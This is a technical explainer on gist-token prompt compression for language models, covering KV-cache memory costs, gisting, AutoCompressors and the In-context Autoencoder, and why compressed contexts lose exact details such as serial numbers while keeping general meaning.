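# Gist-token prompt compression and why it struggles with precise recall

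## How a language model stores its context, and what it means to compress it

Gist-token compression shrinks what a language model has to keep in memory. A language model predicts text one word-piece at a time, and its context is everything it has available when it predicts, such as a question, some documents, an earlier conversation and its own answer so far. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of contexts from about 4,000 word-pieces to 128,000, then to 1 million and even 10 million. A gist-token method trains a model to replace a long stretch of context with far fewer learned vectors, called gist tokens, and to answer from those. This tends to work well for questions about what a text is mainly about, but it often fails when the answer is an exact string from the text, such as a serial number.

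### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model takes in text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Llama 3, a family of open models that Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. At that rate, a context of 128K tokens (131,072, since K here means 1,024) holds about half a million characters, the length of a novel.

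The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, each of which adjusts it. A layer's output for a token is called the token's hidden state. The starting vector for *bank* is the same in every sentence, but after a few layers the hidden state also includes information from the words before it, so it differs between the bank of a pond and a bank that lends money. After the top layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

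Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". The hidden state for *it* has to draw on *chicken* and *road*, the two things the word could refer to. To do this, each layer computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token (and its own), turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

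score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

output(i) = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where the weights wᵢⱼ are the softmax of the scores over all j ≤ i

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. A key works a bit like the label on a folder, the value like the folder's contents, and the query like the search. Each layer runs many of these searches in parallel, in units called heads. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. Each key or value is 128 numbers long.

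### The KV cache and its cost

A token cannot attend to later tokens, so its keys and values stay the same once the model has computed them. The model stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again for every new token. Full attention is the ordinary, uncompressed arrangement, in which every token can attend to all the earlier ones.

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache as a product: 2 (a key and a value) × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number. Llama 3 8B normally runs in a 16-bit format, which takes 2 bytes a number. One token then costs

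32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB,

and a context of 128K tokens costs 16 GiB. (The first Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, did not support contexts that long. The 3.1 version from July does.) Eight billion weights at 2 bytes each come to about 15 GiB. So a full context takes up as much memory as the model itself, a comparison that Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, also make. And that is for one conversation. A server can load the weights once for all its users, but every user's context needs its own cache.

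Newer designs use less cache memory per token. *Minima-KV* (2026) does the same calculation for Qwen3.6-27B, which has more than three times as many parameters, and gets 64 KiB per token because only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention. But the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Four characters of English take four bytes in an ordinary file but 128 KiB in the cache of Llama 3 8B, more than 30,000 times as much. This suggests that the cache may have a lot of unused capacity, but it takes experiments to find out how much text a vector can hold.

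The compression ratio is the number of original tokens divided by the number of gist tokens that replace them. If each gist token takes up as much of the cache as an ordinary token, compressing the 128K context at 4× leaves 32,768 tokens and a 4 GiB cache. At 16×, it leaves 8,192 tokens and a 1 GiB cache.

Compression also saves time. While the model is reading a prompt, every token attends to all the earlier ones, so for long prompts the computation grows with the square of the length. While it is generating an answer, each new token attends to the whole context once. Berton, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *CompLLM* that shortening the context by a factor of C reduces the computation for reading it by a factor of C² and for generating by a factor of C. At 4× compression, these fall to a sixteenth and a quarter of their original amounts. These figures are limits for long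 contexts, and they leave out the compression itself, which has to be done before the first answer, though only once if many questions concern the same document. Short contexts gain little because, according to Singh's analysis, most of their memory traffic comes from loading the weights, which a smaller cache doesn't reduce.

### Four ways to shorten a context

The simplest method deletes words. A program scores each word by how much information it adds, often with the help of a small language model, and drops those that score low. *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of shortening "Earth is the third closest planet to the Sun" to "Earth third closest planet Sun". People can still read the result, and any model can use it.

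Another option is to replace the original with a summary written by a model. In the same example, three sentences of background become two short ones, and the detail that water covers a large part of the Earth's surface is shortened to "with water".

Eviction leaves the prompt unchanged and removes entries from the KV cache, usually those that have received little attention so far. This assumes that those entries will stay unimportant. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) points out that an entry may become critical after it has been removed.

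With gist tokens, the model adds new tokens to the text, learns to pack the text's content into their vectors, and then drops all the original tokens. It doesn't choose among existing words or entries. During training, a change to attention hides the original text from everything after the gist tokens, which forces the model to learn this packing. The compressor writes the gist tokens, and the decoder reads them to produce an answer; the two may be the same model. The compressor usually processes a long input one fixed-length segment at a time. Researchers have also called gist tokens memory tokens, memory slots and summary vectors.

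Unlike deletion and eviction, gist tokens can in principle keep some information from every part of the context, but people can't read them. A person can check a summary for a missing date, but, as Gou notes, it is hard to determine which facts learned vectors have preserved, or where a fact got lost when the answer is wrong.

### One vector, or keys and values at every layer

A gist token passes through all the layers of the compressor, like any other token, and the compressor can save either its last hidden state or its keys and values at every layer. In Llama 3 8B, the last hidden state is 4,096 numbers, or 8 KiB, and the decoder takes it in at the bottom layer as if it were a word's starting vector. The keys and values at all 32 layers take up 128 KiB, the same as for an ordinary token, and the decoder can attend to them directly.

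The difference is a factor of 16. (It would be 64 in a 32-layer model whose query heads each had their own keys and values.) The decoder's cache is the same size either way, because a decoder that receives a single vector computes keys and values from it at every layer, and these fill 128 KiB. But everything in that cache then derives from the 8 KiB vectors. *Cartridges* (2025) points out that methods that work on the cache directly can produce caches that no sequence of input vectors could. *500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) saves keys and values for this reason.

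Systems with the same compression ratio can store different amounts of data, and a system with a lower ratio can even store less than one with a higher ratio. The 128K context takes 1 GiB when compressed 16× and saved as keys and values, but only 256 MiB when compressed 4× and saved as single vectors. The larger store has room for more of the text, though it may not hold more, so comparing two compressors by ratio alone can easily mislead.

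### Measures, and the errors they tolerate

A model working from compressed context can write fluent, sensible text that contains the wrong number. Whether an evaluation detects this error depends a lot on the metric.

*Perplexity* is a score for how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next:

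perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is an average over all tokens, and the model can predict most of them from nearby words, losing a rare detail barely changes it. Suppose a passage of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 10 and contains one number that the model can predict only from the earlier context. If compression cuts the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.001, the model has effectively lost the number, but the perplexity rises only to about 10.07.

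*ROUGE* and *BLEU* compare a model's output with a reference text. ROUGE-L, the usual version here, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU counts how many of the short runs of words in the output also occur in the reference. Both scores can stay high despite a wrong word if the words around it are right. In an example from the 500xCompressor paper, a model regenerates the abstract of a mathematics paper and writes "Kato modules" for "Kato complexes". The error names a different mathematical object but changes only one word out of 68. A harmless paraphrase also lowers the scores, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that information is missing.

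*Question-answering accuracy* is usually measured by exact match, which requires the whole answer to agree with the reference, or by F1, which balances the share of the answer's words that are correct against the share of the reference's words that the answer includes. F1 gives partial credit, so answering "12 May 1978" when the reference is "12 May 1987" scores 0.67 on F1 and 0 on exact match. Both measures are limited because they test only what the questions ask, and sometimes the model already knows the answer. In the solar-system example, a model could name Jupiter as the largest planet even if the compressor had lost the entire passage.

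*Needle tests* deal with that by hiding an arbitrary fact in filler and asking for it. In *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a typical needle is a sentence that gives "the special magic number" for some keyword as 12345. This is a synthetic task, which means a program builds it so that general knowledge doesn't help. It is also a precise recall task, since the score depends on exact reproduction, and it gets harder when the needle is a 32-digit identifier. The test doesn't penalize losing the filler, so if the filler repeats the same few sentences about green grass and blue sky, a compressor could keep only the one odd sentence and get full marks. In the hardest version, the filler consists of other needles and the question could be about any of them, so the compressor has to keep them all.

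*RULER*, the benchmark that Hsieh and colleagues built around such tests, has 13 tasks at lengths from 4K to 128K tokens. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) lists eight needle tasks, two tasks of finding the most common words in a long list, two of ordinary question answering amid distracting paragraphs, and one of variable tracking. In variable tracking, the input sets X1 to 12345, then somewhere later X2 to X1, later still X3 to X2, and the model has to name every variable that holds 12345. The task is dependency-heavy because losing one link makes it impossible to trace the variables after it. RULER checks whether the expected output is present in the answer, so it doesn't penalize extra material, including wrong guesses. Averaging over tasks can also hide failures, since a model that fails variable tracking completely and passes everything else still scores 92%.

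*Reconstruction accuracy* is the most direct test of the gist tokens. A decoder tries to reproduce the original text from them, and the score is the share of tokens it gets right. A synonym counts as an error. Recall of long strings can be poor even when the score is high, because one wrong token makes the whole string wrong. At 95% accuracy per token, if errors are independent, the decoder reproduces a 20-token string correctly only 36% of the time. The score also depends on the decoder. A strong one can guess many ordinary words from the words before them, even if the gist tokens don't contain them, but it can't guess a random identifier this way.

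## Compressing short instructions into one token: the first gist-token experiment

In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) introduced and named gist tokens. They compressed instructions rather than documents, usually a sentence or two that a model would otherwise have to reread with every request. They used models from 2022 and 2023, and later researchers have moved on to much longer texts. But many of them still force a model to compress in the same way, by limiting which tokens can attend to which.

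### Earlier ways to do without a prompt

Gisting grew out of context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had read a prompt that is no longer there. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made a chatbot more helpful, honest and harmless by starting every conversation with 14 invented ones in which the assistant behaved well. This 4,600-word prompt took up most of the 8,192 tokens their models could read at a time.

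Training the model on the text of the prompt doesn't have the same effect. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context expects 64 next. A model that has trained on the list doesn't, though it will catch on to the pattern once the counting starts. Context distillation instead compares predictions with and without the prompt:

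L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Minimizing it pushes the predictions that the model being trained makes without the prompt towards those that the original makes with it. This worked quite well, with people who compared the two versions preferring the one with the real prompt only about 53% of the time.

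Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, did the same with task instructions. On ten language tasks, their 11-billion-parameter model scored 43.4 on ROUGE-L with the instructions and 9.0 without them, because the input then didn't indicate what the task was. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without the instructions, recovering about three quarters of the lost points while processing 11 times fewer tokens.

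Distillation changes the model's weights, so each new prompt requires a new training run. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, kept the weights fixed and replaced the prompt with a soft prompt, a few learned vectors at the start of the input. They learned these vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them in small steps to bring the model's predictions close to those it made with the full text. Each prompt took 75,000 steps, or one to four hours on a GPU.

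In one test of what was lost, they used a paragraph about Frank and Cindy, two bakers in Paris who love to travel. As the number of vectors went down, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) got worse at answering questions about the paragraph. The decline was larger for questions about details that occur only once, such as which continent the couple has yet to visit, than for questions about the main themes, such as what they love to do. With a single vector, the model still gave "Frank" and "France" a higher probability than it did without any context, but most of the other information was lost. The test covered only one paragraph and about a dozen questions, but later researchers found the same pattern in much larger systems.

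One vector was enough when only the general character of a prompt mattered. Wingate and colleagues used a prompt of about 900 tokens, full of offensive sentences, to steer a model away from similar text. A single vector did this at least as well as the full prompt. They suggested that a trained network could compress any prompt quickly, without hours of fitting.

### Predicting the vectors in one pass

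Gisting is such a compressor. Given a new instruction, it produces the replacement in one forward pass, meaning a single run through the model with no further training. Mu and colleagues write t for the instruction, x for an input that goes with it and y for the answer. If t is "Translate this to French", x could be "The cat" and y "Le chat". The compressed instruction is G(t), and the objective is

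L = E [ KL( p_LM(y | t, x) ‖ p_G(y | G(t), x) ) ]

p_LM is a model that reads the full instruction, p_G is the gist model, and E stands for the average over many instructions and inputs. The main change from context distillation is that average over instructions. Askell and colleagues trained a model to imitate the effect of one fixed prompt, whereas a gist model has to learn a procedure that works for prompts it has never seen.

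Mu and colleagues approximated this divergence by training on answers that versions of GPT-3 had already written, so GPT-3 served as p_LM.

The compressor and the decoder are the same language model. Mu and colleagues add one new token, the gist token, to its vocabulary and place one or more copies between the instruction and the input. The copies start from the same vector but become different as they pass through the layers. G(t) consists of the gist tokens' keys and values at every layer. For LLaMA-7B, a 2023 predecessor of the Llama 3 models, that comes to 262,144 numbers per gist token.

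### The attention mask

An attention mask is a table that specifies which tokens can attend to which. With two gist tokens, the translation example becomes "Translate French: G1 G2 The cat", and the mask allows the following:

| Token | Tokens it can attend to |
|---|---|
| Translate | itself |
| French: | Translate, itself |
| G1 | Translate, French:, itself |
| G2 | Translate, French:, G1, itself |
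| The | G1, G2, itself |
| cat | G1, G2, The, itself |

In an ordinary model, *The* and *cat* could also attend to *Translate* and *French*. The gist mask removes those connections at every layer. It also blocks the answer tokens from attending to the instruction, so they can attend only to G1, G2, the input and earlier answer tokens.

To produce French rather than Spanish, the model has to pass information about the target language through G1 and G2, because *The* and *cat* are also cut off from the instruction. When the model gives a wrong answer in training, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the gist tokens collect more useful information and the later tokens use it better. After training, the model can read an instruction once, save the keys and values of the gist tokens, and discard everything before them.

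This procedure rewards the model for storing information in the gist tokens only when that information improves the answers in the training data. If those answers rarely depend on the instruction's exact wording, the model gets little training signal to preserve that wording.

FLAN-T5-XXL, the other model in the experiment, has a separate encoder in which tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Mu and colleagues therefore also stop the instruction and the gist tokens from attending to the input. Otherwise the gist tokens would depend on the input and could not be reused with a different one.

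### The experiment and its results

The training data, Alpaca+, combines two public collections of instructions and answers. It has 130,321 examples and 104,664 different instructions averaging about 20 tokens. Mu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B (7 billion parameters) and FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion) with 1, 2, 5 or 10 gist tokens. They tested each model on 1,000 instructions from the training data with new inputs, 1,000 unseen instructions, and 252 instructions written by people. The last set was the hardest because its instructions were longer (about 26 tokens) and less like the training data.

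Two controls provide high and low reference points for performance. The positive control has a gist token but no special mask, so it can read the whole instruction. The negative control never sees the instruction. A third baseline replaces the instruction with its most distinctive word, so a request to write to your boss about a raise in salary becomes "salary".

ChatGPT compared each model's answers with those of the positive control and picked the better one, or called a tie. A win rate of 50% means that the two were equally good:

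| Model | Seen | Unseen | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, one gist token | 48.6% | 49.7% | 45.8% |
| LLaMA-7B, one keyword | 34.5% | 29.3% | 24.6% |
| LLaMA-7B, no instruction | 31.5% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, one gist token | 50.8% | 46.2% | 42.5% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, one keyword | 35.9% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, no instruction | 29.7% | 25.6% | 29.6% |

A single gist token did almost as well as the full instruction and far better than a single word. But a model that never saw the instruction still won 22% to 32% of the time, partly because the input often reveals the task, so the scale is narrower than it looks. On the human-written instructions, LLaMA's 45.8% win rate is about 85% of the way from the negative control (no instruction) to the positive control (the full instruction), and FLAN-T5's 42.5% is about 63% of the way.

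Three people also rated answers to 100 of the human-written instructions. On average, they gave the LLaMA gist model a win rate of 52.3% and the FLAN-T5 gist model 40.6%, close to the 48.0% and 42.0% that ChatGPT gave them on the same examples.

Using more gist tokens didn't help, and LLaMA did slightly worse with ten than with one. Mu and colleagues suspect that the extra capacity led the model to overfit its training data, but one token may also have already held everything in the instruction. They report compression of up to 26× because the human-written instructions averaged 26 tokens and one gist token replaced each instruction, so the figure doesn't measure how much a gist token can hold. Twenty-six tokens are roughly 100 characters of English, which gave LLaMA more than 2,000 numbers in the gist token for each character.

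Gisting reduced computation by less than it reduced instruction length, which shrank by a factor of 26. Compared with rereading the instruction each time, it cut arithmetic operations by 40% but running time by only 4.2% for FLAN-T5 and 6.8% for LLaMA, because at this scale the hardware spends much of its time moving data rather than calculating. Most systems that run a model like LLaMA keep the instruction in the KV cache instead of rereading it, and compared with that, gisting saved only 0.11% of the operations and 1.0% of the time. It saved more on storage, since the same memory could hold 26 times as many instructions.

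Compressing longer prompts can save more. Shopify, an e-commerce company, has since replaced a prompt of about 6,000 tokens with 1,500 gist tokens. Under heavy load, the median time to complete a request fell from 6.8 to 4.2 seconds. Shopify uses ordinary caching alongside the gist tokens. It fits the tokens to one particular prompt, following Wingate and colleagues' method rather than Mu's, and found that quality declined at compression ratios above 4×.

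### Why the test could hardly reveal lost detail

Most of the instructions contained very little detail to lose. Where a task involved names, numbers or quotations, these were often in the input, which gisting leaves uncompressed. For example, one human-written instruction is to convert a citation into another style. The eight authors' names, the title and the web address are all in the input, where the decoder can copy them, so the gist token only has to convey the kind of task.

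One exception is an instruction that asks the model to choose a category for a news headline and lists the options, so the exact wording it needs is in the compressed part. For a headline about a Banksy exhibition, FLAN-T5's positive control answered "Arts & Culture", but its gist model answered "Culture", which isn't on the list. LLaMA's gist model got it right. Mu and colleagues present the FLAN-T5 error as a typical failure, in which the model has to copy a phrase from the instruction word for word.

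Mu and colleagues also report that gist models sometimes get stuck in a loop. When asked for an example of an automatic table of contents, the LLaMA gist model repeated the same heading for hundreds of tokens. It's less clear that compression causes this. They say that the loops don't occur with the positive control, but in their appendix FLAN-T5's positive control repeats itself at length in a to-do list for a pharmacy.

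The gist models do worse on exact match than their win rates suggest. The LLaMA and FLAN-T5 gist models matched the positive control's answer word for word nearly 50% of the time on seen instructions, 20–25% on unseen ones and about 10% on human-written ones. Random sampling can't explain the mismatched answers, because the models always chose the most probable next token. But many of these tasks have more than one good answer, and the positive control is a separately trained model. It's hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from lost information without knowing how often two uncompressed models would agree.

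The main scores are even less suited to finding such losses. One of them, ROUGE-L, matches words and can miss large differences in quality. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested models playing fictional characters with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. With the prompt, Qwen3-4B's win rate against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 39% to 94.5%, while its ROUGE-L score fell from 0.124 to 0.110.

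A preference judge can recognize a good answer in different words, but it may also overlook a missing requirement. One human-written instruction asks for the top cities in France and the best aspects of each. FLAN-T5's positive control described several cities, and its gist model wrote only about Paris. All three human raters preferred the control. ChatGPT preferred the gist model's answer because it had more detail about the city. The sample judgments in ChatGPT's own instructions were also fairly lenient. In one of them, the task is to write a function that prints "Hello, World", and the winning answer prints "Hello!" (The other answer wasn't a function at all.)

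Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this weakness directly in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They collected 319 pairs of answers in which one followed the instruction and the other didn't, but often had a more appealing tone or format. ChatGPT picked the right answer about half the time, no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues had used ChatGPT to filter out the easier pairs, so this result overstates the problem. But GPT-4 reached only 82.8% accuracy with the best prompting method, while human experts agreed with each other 95% of the time.

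More recent single-token results have a similar limitation. Dong and colleagues fitted one token to each long system prompt, some of them around 3,000 tokens, and kept about 98% of the full prompt's performance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.0% with the full prompt, 81.7% with the token and 73.7% with no prompt, so it could get most of its score without the prompt. The role-playing result is more impressive, since Qwen3-4B's win rate was 94.5% with the full prompt, 92.9% with the token and 39% with neither. But playing a character and solving problems in a given format depend on the general effect of a prompt, and neither test requires the model to repeat an arbitrary string from it.

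Mu and colleagues limited LLaMA's training examples to 512 tokens, including the answer, so they did not encounter gisting's failure on longer texts. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) later examined this problem.

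## Compressing whole documents: AutoCompressors and the In-context Autoencoder

Mu and colleagues could train their compressor on answers, because each instruction in their data came with one. Most documents come with no questions or answers, so a compressor for documents has to learn from the text itself. During training, the model reads the gist tokens and then predicts the text that follows the compressed passage or reconstructs the passage (autoencoding). Researchers developed both methods in 2022 and 2023, and most later systems use at least one.

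### Predicting the text that comes next

*Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2022) splits a text into segments and puts the same gist tokens, called memory tokens in the paper, at both ends of each segment. Both positions are necessary because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. The segment's words can attend to the gist tokens at the start, and the gist tokens at the end can collect new information from the words. The last hidden states of the gist tokens at the end become the gist tokens for the next segment.

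They trained a small 16-layer model this way on Wikipedia articles. With 50-token segments and no memory, its perplexity was 39.05. One gist token lowered this to 28.71 and ten lowered it to 26.37, so the first gist token gave about four fifths of the improvement. Much of that probably came from basic information, such as the topic and how the unfinished sentence began, since the model without memory started every segment with no information from earlier ones.

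The same design could also learn exact recall. Bulatov and colleagues trained it separately to copy random sequences of characters across segments. With 60 gist tokens, it started to make mistakes only when the total length exceeded 720 characters, about a third of which was the input because the model had to write it out twice. Since this model trained only on copying, every character it forgot raised the loss, whereas a model learning to predict ordinary text can forget some characters without raising the loss.

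Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, applied the idea to larger models that had already trained on ordinary text. Their AutoCompressors write 50 gist tokens (they say summary vectors) for each segment of up to 2,048 tokens. The Recurrent Memory Transformer rewrites one fixed set of vectors again and again, whereas an AutoCompressor keeps the gist tokens from every earlier segment, so its memory grows with the document. The loss is the ordinary one for language models, with the gist tokens as additional context:

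L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(xₜⁱ | x₁ⁱ, …, xₜ₋₁ⁱ, σ₍<ᵢ₎)

Here xₜⁱ is token t of segment i, σ₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the gist tokens of all earlier segments, and N is the number of tokens in the document.

Each training step splits a 6,144-token document into four segments of random length. The model reads segment 1, predicting each token from the ones before it, and writes 50 gist tokens at the end. It then reads segment 2 with those 50 gist tokens in front, again predicting each token, and writes 50 more. Segment 3 starts with 100 gist tokens and segment 4 with 150. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. If the model predicted a name in segment 2 badly, the adjustment changes both how it reads the gist tokens from segment 1 and how it writes them.

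To save memory, Chevalier and colleagues cut off this feedback after two compression steps, assuming that the model could learn what to store just from predicting the adjacent segment. This didn't hurt perplexity. But when a detail first matters several segments later, little or no feedback reaches the gist tokens that should have kept it.

Training on prediction rewards the model only for storing details that the next passage mentions again and that the model couldn't have guessed from nearby words. Chevalier and colleagues found that the tokens whose prediction improved most with the gist tokens were often names, dates and places. In one of their hand-picked examples, an article about the Chinese table tennis player Shi Ce, the gist tokens helped the model predict "Ce", "2005" and "Summer" in the next passage, which continues an account of the 2005 Summer Deaflympics. All three occur several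 times in the compressed text. Her date of birth, 15 December 1985, is also in the compressed text, but the next passage doesn't mention it, so the model would have gained nothing in training by storing it.

### How much the AutoCompressor kept

The largest AutoCompressor was a version of Llama-2-7B, which Chevalier and colleagues trained on 15 billion tokens. They measured its perplexity on 2,048 tokens of new text after different amounts of compressed context. For comparison, they trained another Llama-2-7B to read the same context as plain text:

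| Preceding text | Gist tokens | Perplexity with plain text | Perplexity with gist tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 128 tokens | 50 | 5.19 | 5.23 |
| 512 tokens | 50 | 5.06 | 5.16 |
| 2,048 tokens | 50 | 4.88 | 5.11 |
| 4,096 tokens | 100 | 4.80 | 5.08 |
| 6,144 tokens | 150 | 4.76 | 5.07 |

At a compression ratio of 2.6× (128 tokens to 50), the gist tokens gave about 80% of the improvement that plain text gave. At 41× (6,144 tokens to 150), they gave just over half, about as much as 512 tokens of plain text.

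Using more gist tokens per segment didn't close the gap. In tests on a smaller model, OPT-2.7B, 50 worked slightly better than 70 or 100, so space doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Chevalier and colleagues suspect that the training signal is weak, because the model can already predict most tokens from the current segment. The perplexities in the table, 5.40 and 4.76, support this, since they correspond to losses of 1.69 and 1.56 per token. Even gist tokens as good as the full 6,144 tokens of text would lower the loss by only about 7%, and most of that would come from ordinary information about topic and style.

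The AutoCompressor did better on tasks that depend on a general pattern. Chevalier and colleagues compressed worked examples of 11 tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic or judging whether a film review is positive. On the news task, Llama-2's accuracy was 63.3% without examples, 81.2% with 750 tokens of examples in plain text, and 87.6% with 100 gist tokens made from about 1,500 tokens of examples. On eight of the 11 tasks, the best result with gist tokens was higher than the result with 750 tokens of plain text. However, these tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model can do well if it has stored the kind of task and the labels, even if it has lost the examples.

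### Reproducing the text

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, trained the model to reproduce what it had compressed. Their system, ICAE, uses a copy of Llama with LoRA as the compressor. LoRA leaves the model's weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them, which adds about 1% more parameters. The decoder is the original Llama, unchanged, so the compressor has to learn to produce vectors that Llama can already use. The same Llama can still process uncompressed text.

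ICAE trains on two losses. With w₁ to w_L for the passage, w_L₊₁ to w_L₊N for the text after it and m for the gist tokens (memory slots, in the paper), they are

L_AE = −Σ log P(wᵢ | m, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), summed over the passage

L_LM = −Σ log P(wᵢ | m, w_L₊₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), summed over the text after it

and the total is λL_AE + (1 − λ)L_LM. Values of λ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

In a typical step, the compressor reads 512 tokens followed by 128 new ones, whose last hidden states become the gist tokens. The decoder receives these 128 vectors and a marker for the reconstruction task. It predicts the first token of the passage, then the second given the correct first, and so on. For the continuation task, the decoder receives the gist tokens without the marker and predicts the text that follows the passage. Training backpropagates the errors through the decoder but updates only the compressor.

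Reconstruction trains the model to store every detail, including those the text never mentions again, and gives more weight to surprising ones. If the decoder would already give the right token a probability of 0.9, the gist tokens can reduce the loss on it by at most about 0.1 nats. If the token is part of a serial number and its probability would be one in a thousand, they can reduce the loss by up to 6.9 nats. The model can safely drop whatever the decoder can guess from the preceding words. But the loss doesn't depend on what a user will later ask, so missing a page number raises it as much as missing an equally surprising word in the main finding.

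After this pretraining, Ge and colleagues trained ICAE on 240,000 examples, each with a text, a prompt about the text and an answer. GPT-4 wrote the prompts and answers.

At 4× compression, the pretrained ICAE based on Llama-7B reproduced ordinary text almost perfectly up to about 300 tokens. At 500 tokens its median BLEU score was still above 0.98, but the typical reconstruction made its first error about 60% of the way through the text. Ge and colleagues print one restored abstract, about in-context learning (ICL), a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Early on, "large pretrained language models" loses the word "language", which does little harm. Further down, "The results prove that ICL behaves similarly to explicit finetuning" becomes "The experimental evidence proves that ICL behaves like us to the same extent". Ge and colleagues compare such errors to those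 of a person recalling a text from memory, but this one replaces the paper's main finding with a fluent, meaningless sentence.

Good reconstruction also didn't make the gist tokens as useful as the text. GPT-4 compared the answers of Llama-2-7B-chat working from gist tokens with those of the same model working from the original text of about 512 tokens:

| Gist tokens | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
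| 64 | 13.6% | 51.6% | 34.8% |
| 128 | 19.6% | 45.4% | 35.0% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 22.2% | 55.8% |

At about 2× compression, the two were equal. At 4×, a pretrained ICAE based on Llama-2-7B reached a BLEU score of 99.5%, but the model with gist tokens lost more than twice as often as it won. It lost even though the compressor had trained on GPT-4's answers to similar prompts, which may have helped it. Still, ICAE with 128 gist tokens did better than a GPT-4 summary of at most 128 tokens, winning 34.1% of comparisons and losing 17.6%.

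### Restoring random text

Ge and colleagues then tested whether ICAE could restore text that doesn't look like ordinary language. They gave it three kinds of text, each 512 tokens long, and let it use 128 gist tokens for each:

| What ICAE had to restore | BLEU | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 99.3 | 0.01 |
| Patterned text (every token shifted by one) | 3.5 | 1.63 |
| Fully random tokens | 0.2 | 4.55 |

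The patterned text adds 1 to each token's ID number, which replaces the token with the next one in the vocabulary. That is usually an unrelated word-piece, so the result looks like nonsense. The patterned text contains exactly as much information as the original, and anyone who spotted the rule could store it in the same space plus one short instruction, but ICAE lost nearly all of it. If the 128 vectors had worked like a file that stores any 512 tokens, all three scores would have been the same.

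The difference is that Llama can predict normal text. The first Llama models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so specifying one token from scratch takes about 15 bits. Llama-7B had a perplexity of about 9 on ordinary text in Ge and colleagues' continuation test, which means it needed only about 3.2 more bits to identify each token. By this rough calculation, the decoder supplies the other 12 or so bits, nearly four fifths of the total. Much of what looks like memory in ICAE is therefore the decoder predicting likely text, with the gist tokens correcting it where it would have gone wrong.

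In completely random text, earlier tokens don't help the decoder predict the next one. If Ge and colleagues drew the tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary, each one needs 15 bits. A loss of 4.55 means that about 6.6 of those bits were missing, so the gist tokens supplied about 8.4. That is more than twice what they had to supply for normal text, but hardly any of the output was right, because partial information about a token narrows down the options without identifying it.

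This suggests that serial numbers and passwords would be hard to preserve, because the decoder can't predict them any better than random text. But the test is harsher than most real cases. In a normal document, a serial number may be the only random string among hundreds of predictable words, and the vectors could have room for it. ICAE was also trained on ordinary text, so the scores don't show how much random text 128 vectors could hold if the compressor were trained on it.

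Lv, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution Matters*, tested the decoder's role more directly. They trained small models from scratch on known data and combined them as in ICAE, with 4× compression and a frozen decoder. When the compressor and decoder were both trained on web pages, the BLEU score for restoring web pages was 42.1. It fell to 34.7 when the compressor was trained mostly on code, mathematics and scientific papers, and to 27.0 when the decoder had that training instead. A larger decoder also helped more than a larger compressor. A decoder trained only on random characters produced random characters, and all its scores were near zero.

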